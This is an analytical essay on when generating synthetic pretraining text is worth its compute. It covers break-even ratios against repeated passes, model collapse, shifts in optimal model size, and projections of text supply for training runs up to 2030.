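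Roberts and colleagues tested whether outside knowledge is necessary. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a second model of the same size on both the original and the rewritten text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the second model beat the best model trained on the human text alone.

A model trained partly on synthetic text can also outperform the model that generated that text. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, whose training text was about two-thirds human-written, predicted 10 of 16 text collections better than its generator did, despite using far less training compute. It was still well behind on code, which was more plentiful in the generator's training data than in its own.

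Generators also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check samples and found factual errors in 1.8% of human documents, 15.1% of synthetic documents at the smaller scale and 8.7% at the larger scale. In SynPro, the original OLMo2 model produced faithful questions and answers 35% of the time, which rose to 96% with all three rewards.

The variety in synthetic data also runs out. In the smaller of Yang and colleagues' experiments, most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion synthetic tokens and fell at 100 billion. In the larger one, 125 billion gave better results than 250 billion on every test but one. Using more formats, as in BeyondWeb, or updating the generator can postpone this. Yu and Xiong found that the share of synthetic documents with a positive influence dropped quickly as the model memorised them, but stayed higher when they updated the generators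 between rounds.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

Model collapse happens because small losses of variety build up when each model trains only on the output of the one before. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and each model trains on a thousand documents written by the one before. The chance that none of those documents mentions the bird is 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Over many generations, rare subjects disappear this way while common ones survive. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024.

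The losses can't build up in the same way if the human text stays in the training set, because the documents about the bird are still there for every new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse results from replacing old data with new. When they added each generation's output to the existing human and synthetic text, the error stayed bounded.

SynPro also keeps its human text and adds each new batch to the earlier ones. Every synthetic document starts from a human source, which gives a second protection. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning and checked whether the rephrased versions stayed in the same group. With SynPro's generator, 99% did, compared with 42% for the original OLMo2 model. The synthetic text was still somewhat more predictable than human text, so some narrowing remained after only three rounds.

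Developers can easily keep human text separate from synthetic text they generate themselves, but this is harder with new web crawls, which contain unlabelled model output. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023. If developers can't identify newer human text, each new crawl adds less of the material that prevents collapse.

### A higher ceiling or faster learning

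An advantage measured partway through training may disappear later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish data that raises the best performance a model can reach from data that gets it to the same performance sooner. They argue that careful data selection raises the best performance only if the ordinary training text differs from the text the model will face in use and the developer can correct that difference. If the two already match, ordinary training already optimizes for the right text, so careful selection can only save time.

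They tested this by changing the proportions of seven kinds of text for a 160-million-parameter model. The scores are perplexities, which are lower when a model predicts text better.

| Situation | Equal proportions | Five optimised mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test text match | 19.7 | 19.7 to 20.2 |
| Test text comes from a source missing from training | 49.2 | 40.2 to 41.1 |
| Only 300 million tokens available, so small sources repeat | 28.6 | 26.0 to 28.2 |

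In the first case, one mixture led by 3.5 points partway through, but the lead was gone by the end. In the other two cases, the advantage remained at the largest budget tested, and the pattern held at 1.1 billion parameters.

A model that reads a small source too often predicts that source better than new text of the same kind, so scarcity itself creates a mismatch. By this reasoning, synthetic text could raise the ceiling on a data-bound model's performance, as SynPro's results suggest. However, Wang and colleagues tested only the mixing and selection of existing text, so applying their conclusion to generated text is an inference. Their diagnostic would be useful here because it needs only one ordinary training run. The developer compares the model's loss on its training text with its loss on the target text, correcting for how hard each is to predict. A large difference means better data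 may give a lasting improvement.

Roberts and colleagues' results fit this account in a setting where human text was plentiful. Their human text came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web dataset with little good code. Replacing 32% of it with rewrites made almost no difference to how well the model predicted C4, another English web dataset (0.828 bits per byte with the rewrites and 0.827 without). On a collection of programming languages, the same change reduced bits per byte from 1.106 to 0.694, a large improvement, because the generator had trained on much more code and its rewrites contained some of that knowledge. For ordinary web text, a rewritten token was worth about as much as a fresh one, so the compute used to generate it brought no benefit.

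## The ratio at which generation stops being cheap

A developer with plenty of human text can train on fresh text, so generation is worth the compute only if it improves the data. When human text is scarce, the usual alternative is another pass over the same text, so the value of R at which generation stops being worthwhile depends on how much the model still learns from repetition.

### The break-even against another pass

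Take the compute needed to train on one token, 6 × N_t FLOP, as one unit. A run that includes synthetic text takes 1 + R units for each token the model reads. If the average token in that run is worth v_s fresh human tokens, each unit of compute yields v_s / (1 + R) effective tokens. Repeating human text involves no generation, so each unit yields v_r, the average worth of a token in the repeated run. Generating is better when:

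v_s / (1 + R) > v_r

Multiplying both sides by 1 + R and dividing by v_r gives the break-even rule:

**R < v_s / v_r − 1**

If v_s is 0.8 and v_r is 0.4, generation is the better use of compute as long as R is below 1. If v_s is no higher than v_r, generation is not the better use even if it takes no compute. Both v_s and R have to cover the whole run, including any human text in the mixture. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same correction to a later stage of training: if synthetic data is only a fraction κ as effective as real data, matching a given amount of real data takes 1/κ times as much synthetic data.

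*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* provides results for testing the rule on SynPro. Dividing effective tokens by tokens read gives v_s and v_r, and the GPU-hours give R for two of the five cases.

| Trained model | Human text | v_s | v_r | Break-even R | Measured R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion tokens | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.43 | not reported |
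| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.45 | not reported |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| 2 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.06 | 0.42 | 1.54 | not reported |

At 1.1 billion parameters, generation with SynPro took 10.7 GPU-hours per billion effective tokens, less than half the 22.1 that repetition took. At 400 million parameters with 0.8 billion tokens of human text, SynPro took 6.5 and repetition 5.6, so generation took about 16% more. This second result is uncertain because SynPro would have matched repetition with 39.6 billion effective tokens instead of 34.1 billion, and effective-token counts are imprecise at this scale.

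RePro, the method that rephrases with a fixed generator, did worse in the same 400-million-parameter case. Its average token was worth 0.37 fresh tokens, compared with 0.61 for repetition, so it would have used more compute per effective token than repetition even if generation had taken none. At 1.1 billion parameters, its break-even R was 0.20. If RePro generated its text once, its actual R was about 0.05, not counting any extra time to train the generator, so it beat repetition by a small margin.

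### When repetition has stopped helping

Average compute per effective token can hide the choice a developer faces once repetition stops helping. The 400-million-parameter model stopped improving after 10.9 billion tokens of repeated text, which took about 37 GPU-hours and gave 6.6 billion effective tokens. SynPro used 221 GPU-hours and reached 34.1 billion. The additional 184 hours added 27.5 billion effective tokens, or one billion for every 6.7 hours, while more repetition would have added none.

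The break-even rule also works for the next token instead of the average one. Here v_r is the worth of the next repeated token, v_s is the worth of the next synthetic one, and R covers only the additional text. The repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gives the next repeated token a worth of 0.82 fresh ones after four passes, 0.37 after 16 and 0.07 after 40. If the next synthetic token is worth 0.5, generating it is not worthwhile after four passes, but it is after 16 passes if R is below 0.36, and after 40 if R is below 5.7. As v_r approaches zero, the break-even R grows without limit, so in the limit no finite R rules generation out, although the developer might still have a better use for the compute than repeating or generating text.

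Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) studied this extreme case in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They first tuned the number of passes and the weight decay until no small change improved the model, which gave a loss of 3.55. Then they used an 8-billion-parameter generator to rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text to 3.41, about what 1.48 times as much human text would have achieved.

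The rewrites come to about 3.7 billion tokens. If the generator processed the source document again for each rewrite, generation took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training on the rewrites for a single pass would give an R of about 23. The actual R was lower because the model trained on them for more than one pass. In this experiment, the loss levelled off at around 32 rewrites per document, so generating more added little.

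Kim and colleagues raised v_s without generating more text by joining all the rewrites of a document to the original, forming one long "megadocument", instead of shuffling them among unrelated texts. This increased the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times the human text. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of a document increased it to 1.80 times, though this may come more from the larger generator's knowledge.

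Roberts and colleagues compared repetition and rewriting at equal total compute, including the compute used for generation. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens of human text, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% (R = 0.09) when the budget equaled three passes over the human text to 71% (R = 0.47) when it equaled 24. At the larger budget, the best mixture reached about 1.165 bits per byte, while 24 passes over human text gave 1.512. Stopping the repeated run at its best point improved its result only to 1.241. The best mixture combined both methods, with about 58 billion rewritten tokens and nearly five passes over the human text.

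These figures leave out the compute used to pretrain the generator, which was equivalent to one pass. Including it would add 4% to the largest budget and a third to the smallest. Rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but for question answering, human text alone was better up to a budget of six passes.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) provide the main contrary evidence in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and fitted a formula for the most that each method can add to a corpus. With 20 human tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that for a 600-million-parameter model, repetition can add the equivalent of about 4 times the corpus and paraphrasing about 0.7 times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.03. If this is right,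 v_s is below v_r for large models with a normal supply of text, and paraphrasing is worse than repetition at any R.

The 7-billion-parameter figure is an extrapolation to a model almost twelve times as large as any that Qin and colleagues trained. Roberts and colleagues point to their 22-billion-parameter run, in which rewriting still helped, but that run had plenty of human text and so didn't compare rewriting with repetition. Their 3-billion-parameter experiment is a better test. The fitted constants predict that repetition would do slightly better there, but rewriting did better. However, the two teams evaluated their models differently. Qin and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted text from the same collection as the training data, while Roberts and colleagues averaged over 16 sources, including code and social media.

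The studies agree more closely when text is very scarce. SynPro and the megadocument experiments used three or fewer human-written tokens per parameter, and at that level the fitted constants also favour paraphrasing for the smaller models. The evidence for generation is therefore strongest when a developer has at most 15% of the text the Chinchilla rule calls for, and much weaker when the shortage is mild.

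### What generation takes from a fixed budget

When a developer has a fixed amount of compute, generating tokens leaves less for training. If the total is C and R is the ratio of generation compute to training compute, training gets C / (1 + R), so an R of 1 halves the compute available for training.

Because training budgets are growing, the loss can be expressed as the time compute takes to grow by a factor of 1 + R. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the time is 12 × ln(1 + R) / ln 5 months. The last column uses Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year.

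| R | Training compute left | Months of growth lost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.4 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 2.0 | 1.8–2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.2 | 4.6–6.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 10.3 | 9.3–12.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 17.9 | 16.1–20.8 |

The delay in months rises slowly at high R because compute growth compounds. Raising R from 1 to 10 means generation takes ten times as much compute relative to training, but the delay is only about three and a half times as long.

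The figures would rise if growth slowed. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and runs will reach the longest sensible duration, about nine months, by around 2027. Without that third, growth would fall to about 2.9 times a year, and an R of 1 would equal nearly eight months of growth.

These are months of compute growth, which equal months of progress only if the developer could have used the compute productively. A data-bound developer gives up less, because the extra training would have been repeated passes over the same data, from which the model would have learned little. The table's figures also apply only if generation and training compete for the same chips at the same time. A developer who generates text on idle GPUs while preparing a run loses less.

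When human text is plentiful, the reduction in training has to be weighed against any improvement in the data. Roberts and colleagues replaced 32% of the human text with rewrites in their largest experiment, at 10²² FLOP, and the average error fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. Their fitted formula implies that halving the training compute at that scale would raise the error by only about 0.02. By this estimate, R could have reached about 10 before generation cancelled the gain, whereas the actual R was under 0.02. But the gain came mostly from code, social media and mixed web sources. On C4, the rewrites brought no gain, so the break-even R was zero.

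### How the best model size shifts

Generation also changes the best way to divide a budget between model size and text. The Chinchilla calculation describes the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs.

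Suppose every token the model reads is new and takes c FLOP to generate. The budget is then:

6 × N × D + c × D = C, or 6 × D × (N + c/6) = C

The term c/6 adds as much compute per token as c/6 additional parameters would, but it doesn't appear in the loss formula, so the extra compute doesn't make the model more capable.

At the optimum, the last FLOP spent on size must reduce the loss by as much as the last FLOP spent on text. Increasing N by 1% reduces the loss by about 1% of α × A / N^α and adds 1% of the training compute. Increasing D by 1% reduces the loss by about 1% of β × B / D^β but adds 1% of the whole budget, because the new tokens also have to be generated. Setting the two reductions per FLOP equal gives:

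α × A / N^α = (β × B / D^β) / (1 + R), where R = c / (6 × N)

Without generation, R is 0 and the two sides balance. When R is positive, the size term must be smaller relative to the text term, which means training a larger model on fewer tokens.

This example uses a budget of 10²² FLOP and the constants from Qin and colleagues: E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. A 12-billion-parameter generator reads one prompt token per output token, and the developer keeps half the output, so c is 96 billion FLOP, equivalent to 16 billion phantom parameters. The calculation assumes synthetic tokens are as good as fresh human ones.

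| Situation | Model size | Tokens read | R | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 8.7 billion | 192 billion | 0 | 1.871 |
| Generated text, same model size | 8.7 billion | 68 billion | 1.84 | 1.989 |
| Generated text, best model size | 15.3 billion | 53 billion | 1.05 | 1.977 |
| Generated text read four times, best model size | 11.1 billion | 110 billion | 0.36 | 1.905 |

Choosing the best size lowers R from 1.84 to 1.05 but recovers only about a tenth of the loss that generation caused. Training on the text four times recovers most of that loss because it spreads the generation compute over four passes. The last row is slightly optimistic because it counts repeated tokens as fresh.

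A 15.3-billion-parameter model also takes 76% more compute to run than an 8.7-billion-parameter one, so a company with many users may prefer the smaller model despite its higher loss.

Roberts and colleagues also find that the optimum moves towards a slightly larger model and fewer tokens. This shift hardly matters when the generator is small. In their 22-billion-parameter run, the phantom parameters come to less than 0.4 billion, because the generator had only 1.7 billion parameters and produced a third of the text.

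### Other uses for the same compute

**More passes** over the existing data are the obvious first choice. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, the average token in a four-pass run is worth 0.93 of a fresh token. Synthetic text as good as fresh human text would beat that only if R were below about 0.08. The number of useful passes probably falls with scale. Qin and colleagues estimate that four passes suit a model of about 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models or larger corpora need fewer.

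Using compute to train a larger model often works better than using it for more tokens of any kind. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same 5 billion tokens and rewrites of them. They compared 18 pairs of runs with nearly equal total compute, and the larger model did better in 17. Its advantage grew from 0.031 bits per byte with the least compute to 0.088 with the most. In the smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues, doubling the model's size also helped slightly more than adding synthetic text.

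Enlarging the generator is a poor substitute for enlarging the trained model. Roberts and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on text from the 3-billion-parameter generator, which closed at most 22% of the gap between the two trained models when each used its best mixture.

A larger model also exhausts a fixed corpus sooner. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that the penalty for repeating text grows more than proportionally with the number of parameters per unique token. Doubling the model's size without adding text therefore more than doubles the penalty from the same number of passes, which makes larger models and synthetic text partly complementary.

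**Better extraction and filtering** supply fresh human text, which counts as a full token by definition. *Beyond a Single Extractor* ran three ordinary extraction programs, which need no GPUs, on the same web pages and applied the same filter to the results. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one of the programs, so the three together kept 1.7 to 2.2 times as many pages as the average program alone. Atlantic-CC used small trained models for both extraction and filtering, and kept 1.3 times as many tokens as Nemotron-CC's method from the same pages.

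Language models can also extract text from web pages more cleanly than standard programs. The corpus in *AICC* (2025) contains 7.3 trillion tokens extracted by a model, and a language-model judge preferred its documents to those from a standard program in 72% of 10,000 comparisons. But raw pages are long. *Dripper* (2025) found that 29% of sampled pages exceeded 32,000 tokens and 21% exceeded 128,000, mostly because of layout code. A 600-million-parameter model needs about 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP to read 32,000 tokens, three times what a 3-billion-parameter generator needs to rewrite a 1,000-token document. Dripper avoids much of this computation by shortening the page and classifying its blocks instead of writing out the text.

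Ostapenko and colleagues directly compared filtering with rephrasing, counting the compute for both. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 10% medical text. Rephrased text gave better results at small budgets, but filtered web text overtook it as the budget grew. The rephrased text was less varied, which probably explains why it stopped helping. Medical text is common on the web, but filtered text would run out sooner in a field with few web pages.

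In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. By the break-even rule, a twelvefold gain would justify an R of up to 11. However, they didn't test synthetic data, and their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. They suspect that larger models gain less from careful data selection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on it more times.

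**Licensed text** costs money instead of compute, so the comparison has to be in dollars. Suppose training on a token costs t and generating one costs g. A synthetic token worth v_s then costs (t + g) / v_s per effective token, and a licensed one costs t plus the licence fee. Licensing is cheaper when the fee is below:

(t + g) / v_s − t

For a model of Marin's size, training on a trillion tokens costs about $194,000 on rented H100s at 40% utilisation. Generating a trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b costs roughly $100,000. If v_s is 0.5, the highest fee worth paying is about $394,000 per trillion tokens, or 39 cents per million, which comes to four cents for a 75,000-word book. If v_s is 0.1, the highest fee worth paying for the same book is 27 cents.

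Few publishers would accept such prices for a whole book. Licensing makes sense mainly for information that generators don't have, or when additional synthetic text no longer helps. In those cases v_s is close to zero and the formula sets no upper limit on the fee.

Paying people to write new text is even less affordable. In the post-training experiments of *Human or Synthetic?*, budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought too few human-written examples to train on properly, so the researchers added a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 examples.

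Some published estimates overstate the cost of generation. Ostapenko and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs $500,000 to $1 million, but their stated assumptions, an A100 that costs $2 an hour and performs 300 trillion FLOP per second, give about $26,000. NVIDIA's benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B implies almost the same amount.

### Ranges of R

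The ranges below come from this section's calculations, and no source gives them as limits. The boundaries of 0.2 and 1.5 are close to the lowest and highest break-even values for SynPro. The last column shows how much more an average token must be worth in a run with generated data than in a run with repeated data to justify the compute used for generation.

| R (derived) | Months of growth lost | Pipelines in this range | Required v_s / v_r |
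|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Up to 1.4 | A 3-billion-parameter generator rephrasing half the text for a model with 23 billion active parameters (0.04); a 12-billion one doing so for a model with 55 billion (0.07) | Up to 1.2 |
| 0.2 to 1.5 | 1.4 to 6.8 | SynPro (0.24 and 0.36); Nemotron-CC's text for an 8-billion-parameter model, with prompts counted (0.38); Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, with its first training run counted (1.08 and 1.25) | 1.2 to 2.5 |
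| Above 1.5 | More than 6.8 | SYNTH for its four models together (2.6) or for the 600-million-parameter model alone (7.3); REWIRE for a 7-billion-parameter model (17) | More than 2.5 |

In the lowest range, generation takes so little compute that the quality of the text matters far more. In the middle range, generation is worthwhile if the developer is severely short of text and has already made the first few passes over it. Above a ratio of 1.5, SynPro's measured advantage over repetition would no longer justify the compute, except where further passes have stopped helping.

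The same pipeline can move from one range to another. If the trained model in the REWIRE experiment had 55 billion active parameters instead of 7 billion, R would fall from 17 to about 2.2. Training two such models on the same text would halve it to 1.1.

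## Whether generated text can supply the largest training runs to 2030

If the generator's size is fixed, R falls as the trained model grows, so generation should take the smallest share of compute in the largest runs. Those runs also need the most text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of C FLOP needs about √(20 × C / 6) tokens.

### How large the runs are

The companies with the strongest models usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed some information about its own in December 2026. A report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They include some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure also covers post-training.

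McCandlish's "most" does not rule out larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model due in 2027. Anthropic has confirmed neither number.

OpenAI has published less about compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) plots the company's pretraining loss against dates instead of FLOP. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, based on estimates by Epoch AI.

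For 2030, Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It worked out how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, without synthetic text | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

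Epoch AI expects power to run short first and chips second. Such a run could be feasible and still be unlikely, because it would also need investors willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Training compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to rise from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI now estimates for frontier models. It would have to grow 6.7-fold a year if it started from 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast therefore looks plausible for the company with the largest runs, but ambitious for a company whose runs are about the size of those for most Claude models.

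The Chinchilla rule gives about 18 trillion tokens for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 58 trillion for 10²⁷ and 816 trillion for 2 × 10²⁹. The last figure is 23 times the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data.

### How much text there is

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and already includes the benefit of training on it several times. Epoch AI estimated that this stock could support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The simple rule gives about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is close enough for a forecast this uncertain.

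The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022, Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. It then raised the figure about fivefold because new results showed that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. Neither change involved finding more text. Parekh still cited the 2024 figure in October 2026.

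If training repeats each token two to five times on average, the 300 trillion tokens correspond to 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens. That is still far more than any public dataset contains. Atlantic-CC, for example, has 17.1 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 240 trillion. Limited access to web text explains part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after deduplication, but that existing collections such as Common Crawl hold only about 100 trillion, so a developer who wants the rest has to crawl it.

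Epoch AI projects that the web will also grow by about 50% between 2024 and 2030. AI will write some of the new text. Parekh reports a finding by the company Graphite that the share of new English web articles written by AI passed half in late 2024 and then levelled off.

Epoch AI reaches its much higher range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by adding other media and several passes. (Elsewhere the same analysis gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which fits its range of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP better.) Its example of how the high end could come about has four steps:

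- The web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
- The total doubles by 2030.
- Filtering removes 80%.
- The model reads the rest ten times, which comes to roughly 20 quadrillion.

The number of image and video tokens depends heavily on how many tokens represent each picture. Epoch AI's central guess is 22 per image or second of video, which gives about 400 trillion tokens for 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Chameleon-34B, a model that handles both text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images and video would come to about 20 quadrillion tokens before any growth in the data or repetition, so a larger token count doesn't always mean there is more to learn.

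### A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The example below is calculated from the formulas in earlier sections, and no developer has announced such a run. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 41 trillion parameters, all active, and 816 trillion training tokens. Of these tokens, 316 trillion are human text, about equal to Epoch AI's estimate of the total stock. The other 500 trillion are generated, and the model trains on them once.

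For each token that enters the training set, the generator processes four, so (1 + p + h) / a = 4. This would be the case if sources and rewrites are equally long, the generator does no hidden reasoning and the developer keeps half the output. Checking takes no significant compute. Generation then takes:

2 × N_g × 4 × 500 trillion FLOP

A generator with 30 billion active parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.06% of the training run. That is more than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models from start to finish. A generator as large as the trained model needs 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 82% of the run.

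The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter may understate how much text a developer would need. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on over 360 tokens per active parameter, and one estimate puts the best ratio for a very sparse mixture of experts at about 240. At 240, the same compute would train a model with 12 trillion active parameters on 2,830 trillion tokens. If the human text stayed at 316 trillion tokens, about 2,510 trillion would have to be synthetic.

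| Active parameters of the generator | Generation compute as a share of training, 20 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1 trillion | 2% | 10% |
| Same as the trained model | 82% | 118% |

Raising the ratio increases the amount of synthetic text fivefold, but a small generator still uses well under 1% of the compute. Generation would also be well under 1% of the cost. At the rate Pleias measured for SYNTH, generating 500 trillion tokens would take 38.5 million H100-hours, or $77 million at $2 an hour. The training run would take about 31 billion B200-hours at 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak, or roughly $100 billion at the rental price used earlier. Chips should be cheaper by 2030, but that would lower both costs.

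The first row applies only if a model over a thousand times the size of a 30-billion-parameter generator can learn something from the generator's text. For rephrasing, the plateau in generator quality is encouraging, but it comes from tests that trained far smaller models. The example also extrapolates to fifty times the volume of K2-Horizon's synthetic text.

Another assumption is that the developer spends all 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A developer who puts half the compute into reinforcement learning needs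 only 577 trillion pretraining tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, which would cut the synthetic part from 500 trillion to about 260 trillion.

### Compared with the text that services already produce

To supply the 500 trillion tokens, the generator would have to generate a quadrillion tokens and process another quadrillion as input. In 2024, Sam Altman gave generating a quadrillion tokens as an example of something that seemed inefficient. Parekh recalls Altman saying that year that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 20 years to generate a quadrillion tokens.

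Commercial volumes have since grown much larger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's 2026 developer conference that its products process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The 2 quadrillion tokens in the example would be about 19 days of that traffic. The comparison is rough, because Google's total covers models of many sizes and probably has a different ratio of input to output tokens. Still, it suggests that the industry can already run models at the necessary volume.

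The traffic itself has limits as a source of training text. Google's figure includes inputs, which can be much longer than the outputs, as when someone uploads a long report for a one-paragraph summary. Many requests are also alike, such as those for emails declining a meeting, and the answers to them contain little that a model hasn't seen. Nobody checks most of the answers.

Users' prompts may be more useful than the models' replies, since they can include corrections, unpublished documents and details of people's work that appear nowhere on the web. But developers have less freedom to use them. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that developers will train on non-public data such as instant messages at scale, because of legal problems and because the data is split among competing companies.

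### Whether images, video and generated text can fill the gap

In its estimate of the text stock, Epoch AI expects developers to overcome the shortage, most likely through synthetic data, other media and more efficient learning, because they will invest more in these methods as text becomes scarce. In its analysis of 2030, it expects synthetic data to help but leaves it out of the totals because the evidence was mixed.

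Without synthetic text, the low end of Epoch AI's data range is 450 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 2030 run is more than three times as large and would need 816 trillion tokens. Images and video make up much of the 450 trillion, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little research on whether training on them improves a model's command of language. If it doesn't, the developer has to generate about as much text as in the example above.

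Epoch AI also estimated what generation would cost if the aim is to go beyond the generator's own level. The target model takes ten times as much training compute as the generator, so under the Chinchilla rule it has about 3.2 times as many parameters. To write text good enough for this model, the generator reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute per token. Earlier work by Epoch AI had found that such reasoning improves answers about as much as training the model with ten times the compute. In the formula for R, this means an h of 9 and a generator 1/3.2 the size of the trained model:

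R = (1 / 3.2) × 10 / 3 ≈ 1

Total compute therefore doubles. The resulting delay of about five months doesn't build up, because every later model pays the same proportion.

Epoch AI calls the estimate very speculative. Its most doubtful step is going from answers to training text. Reasoning helps a model solve a problem, but it can't supply facts the model lacks, such as what happened in a town council meeting. For rephrased pages, the estimate is probably too high, because developers have gotten good results from small generators that don't reason.

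A developer could also do without the extra text for a while by making the model larger. Epoch AI's calculations for a fixed 300 trillion tokens suggest that larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before the gains level off. Spending 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 300 trillion tokens would require a model with 111 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as in the example, and running it would take 2.7 times as much compute per token. Companies with many users therefore have a reason to generate extra text and keep the model smaller, even when they could train without that text.

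### A slowdown after 2028

One argument for a slowdown is that much of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. The hardware for one frontier training run cost about $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which no company could afford unless AI had become far more profitable. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase like the one expected between 2022 and 2028 would take about 22 years.

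Text runs short at about the same time in this account. A sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, at 240 tokens per active parameter. If only 100 trillion good tokens exist, the model would have to train on them 14 times. Under the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, those 14 passes would be as useful as about 970 trillion fresh tokens, and later studies suggest they would be less useful than that.

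Compute spending shows no slowdown so far. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These figures don't settle the question, because they cover more than a single training run and the argument predicts trouble only at the end of the decade.

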